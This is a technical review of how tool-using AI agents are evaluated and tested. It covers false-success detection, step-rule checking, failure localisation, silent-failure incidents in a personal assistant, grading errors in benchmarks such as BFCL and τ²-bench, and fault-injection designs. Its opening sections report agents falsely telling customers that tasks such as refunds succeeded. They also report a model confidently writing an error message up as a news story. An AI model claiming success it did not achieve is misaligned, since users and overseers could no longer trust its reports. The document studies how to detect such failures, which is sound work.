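Teams can't read every conversation, so many ask a language model to review the records. A good reviewer would at least find the runs in which the agent claimed to have finished a task but hadn't. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline agent might say that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

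Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so it can detect failures regardless of what the agent said. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming success. These false claims occurred in nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so this check may not fully explain the lower rate.

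Five models, with several prompts, then tried to tell false successes from real ones. The best combination of model and prompt had an AUROC of 64, where 50 is chance. A much simpler detector scored between 82 and 85 on new tasks. It learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs accompany false success, and it takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model acting as judge.

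The agent's tone seems to have influenced the judges, which rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure, whether or not the task had succeeded. Removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58 to 64. Giving it the full task specification left the score at 63. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

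Advani reports that if reviewers can look at 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%, but this comparison favours the detector too much. Of the runs each method flagged, 58% were false successes for the judge and 50% for the detector. If both had flagged the same number of runs from the same pool, the judge would therefore have found more false successes than the detector. The figures are consistent if false successes made up about 7% of the detector's pool and about half of the judge's, as in the set Advani built for testing judges. In that case, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs could have found only 21% of the false successes in its pool.

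A second test, on coding agents in the AppWorld benchmark, has a similar problem. The best judge scored 54 and the detector 95, but every run in the judges' test had failed, so a judge that correctly marked all of them as failures would have scored about 50. The AUROC gap on τ²-bench is better evidence because the mix of runs does not affect it.

The detector can help a team choose which conversations to read. In 1,000 τ²-bench runs with about 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs, about 50 of them correctly. It needs retraining for each domain, since its score fell to between 66 and 70 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without new examples. Confident wording can also mislead it. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the detector and the judges changed in about 20% to 25% of cases. For a refund or a booking, checking the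 database with code afterwards is more reliable.

#### Checking the steps as well as the outcome

An agent can get the right result in one run despite skipping a step that would matter in another. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool schemas. It then uses a separate model prompt to check the recorded run against each group of rules. One prompt checks whether every argument has a source in the conversation, similar to ProvenanceGuard but after the run.

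AgentPex was applied to 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that conflicted with others. The agent cancelled them, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had announced success without looking up the reservations again. If the cancellation tool had failed silently, the agent would still have told the customer that the flights were cancelled.

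AgentPex also took points off for four remarks that were too polite or subjective, so a low score does not necessarily mean a serious problem. The expected sequence of steps is a model's prediction, and an agent may have a good reason to depart from it. A developer could use the individual findings, such as "never re-checked a cancellation", and ignore the total score.

#### Finding the step that caused the failure

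Once a team knows that a run failed, it has to find out where. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentScope to do this. AgentScope turns the run into a graph of steps, each with a purpose, an action and a result. A model then looks for ten types of failure one at a time, for example by checking whether a tool call fits the purpose of the step before it. After that, it chooses the candidate failure that best explains the outcome.

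To test the system, the researchers took successful runs and inserted an error that made each one fail, which gave them 303 failed runs with a known cause. The ranges cover different base models and reviews done with and without the correct solution.

| | One-pass judge | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact step | 1–4% | 28–35% |
| Named the right type of failure | 18–21% | 42–46% |

AgentScope had an advantage here because the researchers inserted the same ten types of failure that it looks for. The results were closer on Who&When, a dataset in which people marked the mistakes. With GPT-5.1 as the base model, a simpler method that reads the run step by step did about as well as AgentScope. This is partly because Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one.

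Even in the better case, AgentScope pointed to the wrong step about two times in three. It took between 25 and 750 seconds per run. Every run in these tests had failed, so the results don't show how often it would report an error in a successful one.

### Incidents in one live system

Public accounts of silent failures in real systems are rare. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 from an eight-week period in a personal assistant that had about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner regular digests. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, and most of them kept passing throughout. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% were found because a person reading the output noticed something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow.

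In one incident, a server error turned into a news story:

1. A malformed character in some collected text cut short a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the request with a 400.
3. A script printed the error message into the same channel as its data, and the next program saved the message as a piece of news.
4. Another model, which had to find themes in the news, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
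5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as part of an ordinary digest.

The failure produced a visible error at the second step but none from the third step onward. A one-line code change that sent error messages to a separate channel stopped the failure from carrying over into later steps.

An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because other jobs had used up a provider's free quota. The provider's reply had included this cause, but three programs in a row each dropped part of the reply before passing it on. A log of the original error text would have shown the cause immediately.

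The 60-day incident involved backups to an external disk. The operating system was refusing access to scheduled programs, including the tools Wu was using to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu's tools now label refusals separately from empty results.

These incidents come from a single system, whose owner classified them with help from Claude. Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the study can't show how many problems those checks prevented. The incidents are more useful for showing how errors move through a system than for estimating how common those errors are.

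A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes an attempt to automate the reading. Five simple rules scan the output for signs seen in earlier incidents, such as error codes in a news digest. If a rule finds a match, a language model reviews the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. Software discards any quotation that isn't in the text. Wu added this requirement after the model, having seen only the beginning and end of a long document, wrongly reported that the document was cut off.

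The rules caught all six known patterns in Wu's test but none of four new ones, and they raised no false alarms on four clean examples. Of 24 incidents, 16 left no trace in text that a user would read, so an observer of this kind could not have found them. During 12 days of live use, the observer reported nothing, which could mean that nothing went wrong or that it missed something. Wu had decided beforehand to report the precision as undefined in that case.

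The observer also produced ten silent failures during development. Similarly, 67 of the original system's automatic checks had run an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu found out only by deliberately breaking the system whenever a new check went in, to make sure the check would fail.

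## Testing for these failures before release

Before release, when a wrong answer does no harm, a team can test a system by breaking it on purpose, as Wu did. Each test needs a way to decide whether the agent did the right thing.

### Four ways to grade a call

Suppose a test repeats the request to book a 30-minute call with Ana Ferreira on Friday, January 8, at 3 p.m. to discuss the renewal. Software can grade the agent in four ways, and each can produce the wrong grade.

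| What the software checks | Bad result that passes | Good result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The call, against a reference call | The test's author misread the date, and the agent made the same mistake | The topic is `renewal` instead of `the renewal` |
| Whether the call runs | The call books Tomas Lind | The calendar service is down for a minute |
| The final state of the calendar | The agent books Tomas, cancels and then books Ana, so Tomas gets two pointless emails | The booking has a different but harmless reminder setting |
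| The final answer | The agent reports a booking that doesn't exist | The answer gives the time as "15:00", and the software searches for "3 p.m." |

Checking the final state is a good default for tools that change something. It doesn't work for searches, because an agent that never searched would leave the database in the same state. For the people search, grading the arguments that reach the server works better, as long as the test accepts every correct version of the call.

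### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that function calling had no standard test before theirs because it is hard to decide whether a call is valid and to collect a varied set of real functions. For single calls, BFCL parses the model's output into a function name and arguments and compares them with an answer key. For longer tasks, it runs the calls in simulated environments and compares the resulting state with the expected one.

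Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, announced version 4 in July 2025, and Huang still used that version in November 2026. It added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. EvalScope, a toolkit that can run the benchmark, gives the formula for the overall score:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The agentic part covers web search and memory, so single calls to ordinary functions count for little in the overall score. A model that scores 50 on the agentic and multi-turn parts and 90 on the other three gets 62 overall, the same as a model that scores 62 on all five parts. A developer should therefore look at the separate scores, including the one for a multi-turn subset that leaves out a required parameter to test whether the model asks for it.

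#### How often the grades are wrong

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 graded runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the grades (18.5%).

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs reviewed | Grades the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and text in the answer | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL version 4 | Reference calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
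| MCP-Atlas | A language model checks the claims in the answer | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

In a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the benchmark marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the expected one. In some of those 20 runs the agent had skipped a necessary action, but in others the final state differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the task. Each benchmark's figure comes from runs by a single model, so the rates could differ for other agents.

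In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the remaining ones. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the right state. The benchmark failed the agent because its answer did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without processing either return, and passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

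Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark as a remedy. It checks the final state with code and uses a language model only to judge qualities such as clear communication. The model can't overrule a failed state check. The benchmark's grades matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases, but this was measured on its own 70 tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts passed.

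#### An answer key that breaks the schema

BFCL's answer key for the function `add_postgres_server` requires a `nickname` argument, but the published schema doesn't declare one. The user supplied the nickname in seven of the eight queries Huang tested, yet neither GPT-5.6 model got any of them right. A model that follows the schema will always fail this test, and constrained decoding based on the schema would block the expected answer.

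Other answer keys have similar problems. In Huang's breakdown of the 121 queries that neither model answered correctly, I count 39 where the key requires something that the request and schema leave open or rule out. Ten of these involve a date without a year, and four require a value outside the schema's enum.

The two models wrote identical rejected calls for 78 of the 121 queries. When different models write the same call and it doesn't match the answer key, a developer should check the answer key first.

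An average score can also hide a large difference between two groups of queries. GPT-5.6 Luna got 59.1% of 323 queries right. It scored 94.5% on those that the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol could answer from the published documentation, and 2.0% on most of the rest. A better description could raise the score on the first group only slightly.

### What a simulated API leaves out

Many tests replace the real API with a simulator, which costs little to call and gives more stable results. Li and colleagues report that ToolBench, an early benchmark, called live APIs that proved unreliable. Its successor, StableToolBench, reuses stored responses and has GPT-4 Turbo simulate others.

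A simulator that works from documentation returns what the documentation implies. If an agent sends `51-200` to a simulated people search, the simulator will probably return people at companies of that size or reject the format. The real server ignores the filter and returns 160,884 people, and this behavior is undocumented. An agent that always writes the range with a hyphen could get a perfect score in the simulator and fail on every such search after release.

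Training a simulator on real traffic could help, but only if the recordings include badly written filters. A more direct fix is to run the differential probe on the live server and program the simulator to respond the same way.

### Turning API tests into agent tests

Companies often have tests for their APIs already. Bandlamudi and colleagues adapt this kind of testing to agents in five steps:

1. A language model reads the API's description and writes test inputs. Some contain only the required parameters, some contain all of them, and others contain a selection.
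2. Software sends each input directly to the API and saves the response as the expected result.
3. Another model rewrites the input as a request that a user might make.
4. An agent receives the request, with the right tool among similar ones from the same application.
5. Software compares the agent's calls and results with the saved ones.

Researchers analysed 750 test cases from three enterprise applications. Writing natural requests was difficult because an ordinary prompted model tended to list the parameters one after another. A request for "seniority vp", for example, would test only whether the agent can copy the parameters. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a small model to write more natural requests and had another model score them for accuracy and fluency.

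The saved response can also be wrong. If the test input contains `51-200`, the direct call and the agent's call will both return 160,884 people, so the agent will pass the test. Probing the server first would prevent this.

### Tests that need no answer key

A metamorphic test changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this to agents by rewording requests, with changes that include synonyms, different date formats, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The agent must reach an equivalent final state, though it can take different steps to get there.

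For searches, the relations concern sets of results. If *R* is the set of people a search returns, then

- adding a filter should only shrink the results: *R*(`vp` and `51,200`) ⊆ *R*(`vp`);
- two size ranges that don't overlap should have almost nobody in common: *R*(`51,200`) ∩ *R*(`201,500`) ≈ ∅.

The first test misses an ignored filter, because a search with `51-200` returns the same 160,884 people as a search without it, and every set is a subset of itself. The second test catches the problem, because `51-200` and `201-500` would return the same people. The counts alone show this, since two separate groups of 160,884 can't fit into a total of 160,884. A few people may appear in both ranges if they have two jobs.

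A model can pass the rewording test by making the same mistake every time, such as translating every wording of "vice president" into `director`. A team therefore still needs some requests with known answers.

### Designing an injected fault

In fault injection, a wrapper around the tool deliberately returns an error or bad data. This one makes the people search ignore the size filter:

```python
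class FaultyTool:
    def __init__(self, tool, fault, applies, first_call, repeats):
        self.tool, self.fault, self.applies = tool, fault, applies
        self.first_call, self.repeats = first_call, repeats
        self.calls = self.fired = 0

    def __call__(self, args):
        self.calls += 1
        if (self.calls >= self.first_call
                and self.fired < self.repeats
                and self.applies(args)):
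            self.fired += 1
            return self.fault(self.tool, args)
        return self.tool(args)

def has_size(args):
    return "employees_range" in args

def drop_size(tool, args):
    return tool({k: v for k, v in args.items()
                 if k != "employees_range"})
```

Kraishan set each fault to fire on the first suitable call at or after a step equal to half the number of user turns. Because agents make several calls per turn, this point came early in the task. The median fault fired at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. Faults tied to one tool fired in fewer than three-quarters of trials, because some agents never called that tool again. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired. This is reasonable, but the remaining trials may favour agents that work in a particular way, so a report should include the number excluded.

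Simulated failures should last as long as real ones. A timeout might happen once, whereas a server that ignores a filter will do so every time. If the wrapper ignores the filter only once (`repeats=1`), an agent can get correct results by repeating the search, which wouldn't work on the real server. For a booking, the test should include one timeout before the booking goes through and one after, because only the second can lead to a duplicate.

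As a baseline, the same agent should also attempt the same tasks with no fault injected. Otherwise, testers will blame the fault for failures on tasks the agent could never do.

Before collecting any data, Kraishan's software checked on every task that clean runs contained no faults and that each fault fired exactly once, at the right point. It also checked that a corrupted value differed from the real one but kept its type, and that the corruption left the environment's state unchanged. Without such checks, if a fault never fired, the agent would appear to have recovered from it perfectly.

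### Three benchmarks of unreliable tools

#### ReliabilityBench

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran twice in every combination of two agent types and three levels of rewording, both with and without faults. Another 320 runs tested individual faults, bringing the total to 1,280.

Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160). GPT-4o's success rate fell by a similar amount. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, although 20 tasks is a small sample.

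The evidence on individual faults is much weaker. Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a server refuses calls that come too fast, do the most damage, because agents succeeded in 93.75% of those runs, compared with 96.25% of runs with mixed faults. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only two runs. Both models tested are also old.

#### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of noise to existing benchmarks. User noise includes vague or contradictory requests, and tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and false results. A language model generated the noise from a prompt that the researchers had tuned to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the same prompt for every agent.

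Noise lowered accuracy across 24 models by an average of 20.8% relative to noise-free runs. Tool noise had a larger effect than user noise. GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-Bench, for example, fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a task hurt more than noise at the start or end, so a test that always breaks the first call may be too easy.

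Because the researchers tuned the noise to cause failures, the 20.8% doesn't predict how much accuracy an agent will lose in ordinary use. Li and colleagues also point out that the tool noise has no category for an ignored filter.

#### ToolBench-X

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, present ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with simulated tools. Each task has one of five kinds of fault:

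| Fault | Example from the people search | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The total arrives as `"1,284 people"` instead of a number | 58% |
| Specification drift | The server has renamed `employees_range` | 42% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two databases give Ana different employers | 32% |
| Execution failure | The search times out | 33% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the server drops an argument | 26% |

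Software ran both the fault-free solution and a recovery path for every task to confirm that it could still be solved. The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked. The researchers then gave a second chance to agents that had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. Most of these agents could recover once they knew the problem, so a specific error message may help more than allowing more retries.

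### Noise and the number of runs

An agent can behave differently each time it does the same task. Kraishan's fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, so a tester who expected every run to match would have attributed nearly 37 percentage points of ordinary variation to the faults.

Huang measured the same problem by repeatedly evaluating identical tool descriptions. In 95% of comparisons, a tool's cost index in one evaluation was between 0.64 and 1.56 times its index in another. Under a common rule that counts a 10% reduction as an improvement, 11.9% of the comparisons for GPT-5.6 Luna would have shown an improvement even though the descriptions had not changed.

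The grader can add more noise. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The benchmark's grader writes new criteria for each run, but the agent's behaviour also varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time.

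Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| True failure rate | Missed in 50 runs | Missed in 150 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost never | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 598 |
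| 0.1% | 95% | 86% | 2,995 |

Testing many different requests is a better way to find values that always fail than repeating a few. Suppose 2% of requests always fail because they need a job level the server doesn't recognise. A team that runs 10 requests 15 times each has an 82% chance of missing the problem, despite making 150 runs. Repeats are useful for measuring how much the results of a single request vary.

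### A test plan for the people search

| Test | What to run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each legal value, altered values for each filter, and pairs of size ranges that don't overlap | The server ignores a filter or returns nothing for a value it should recognise |
| Parser and validator | Saved outputs with a cut-off call, `former` as the employment status, and an invented `company_size` field | A changed or incomplete call reaches the server |
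| Ordinary requests | 150 different requests on the live API | The filters sent don't match the request, or the answer contains an unsupported number |
| Missing information | 30 requests without a job level | The agent guesses one |
| Rewording | 30 requests in four wordings each, including other languages the users speak | The filters differ between wordings |
| Faults | The same 30 requests with a timeout, a server error passed on as an empty list, missing records and an ignored size filter | The user receives a wrong result stated as fact |
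| Noise | The 150 ordinary requests again, with nothing changed | None; the difference between the two runs shows how much scores vary by chance |

The agent can't tell from the payload that the size filter was ignored, so this fault is a test of whether the application's own checks catch it. The fault tests need a run of the same 30 requests without faults for comparison. A person should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

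The server, parser and validator tests don't need a language model, so they can run every day and catch changes the API provider hasn't announced. The other tests should run again whenever the team changes the model, the prompt or the schema.
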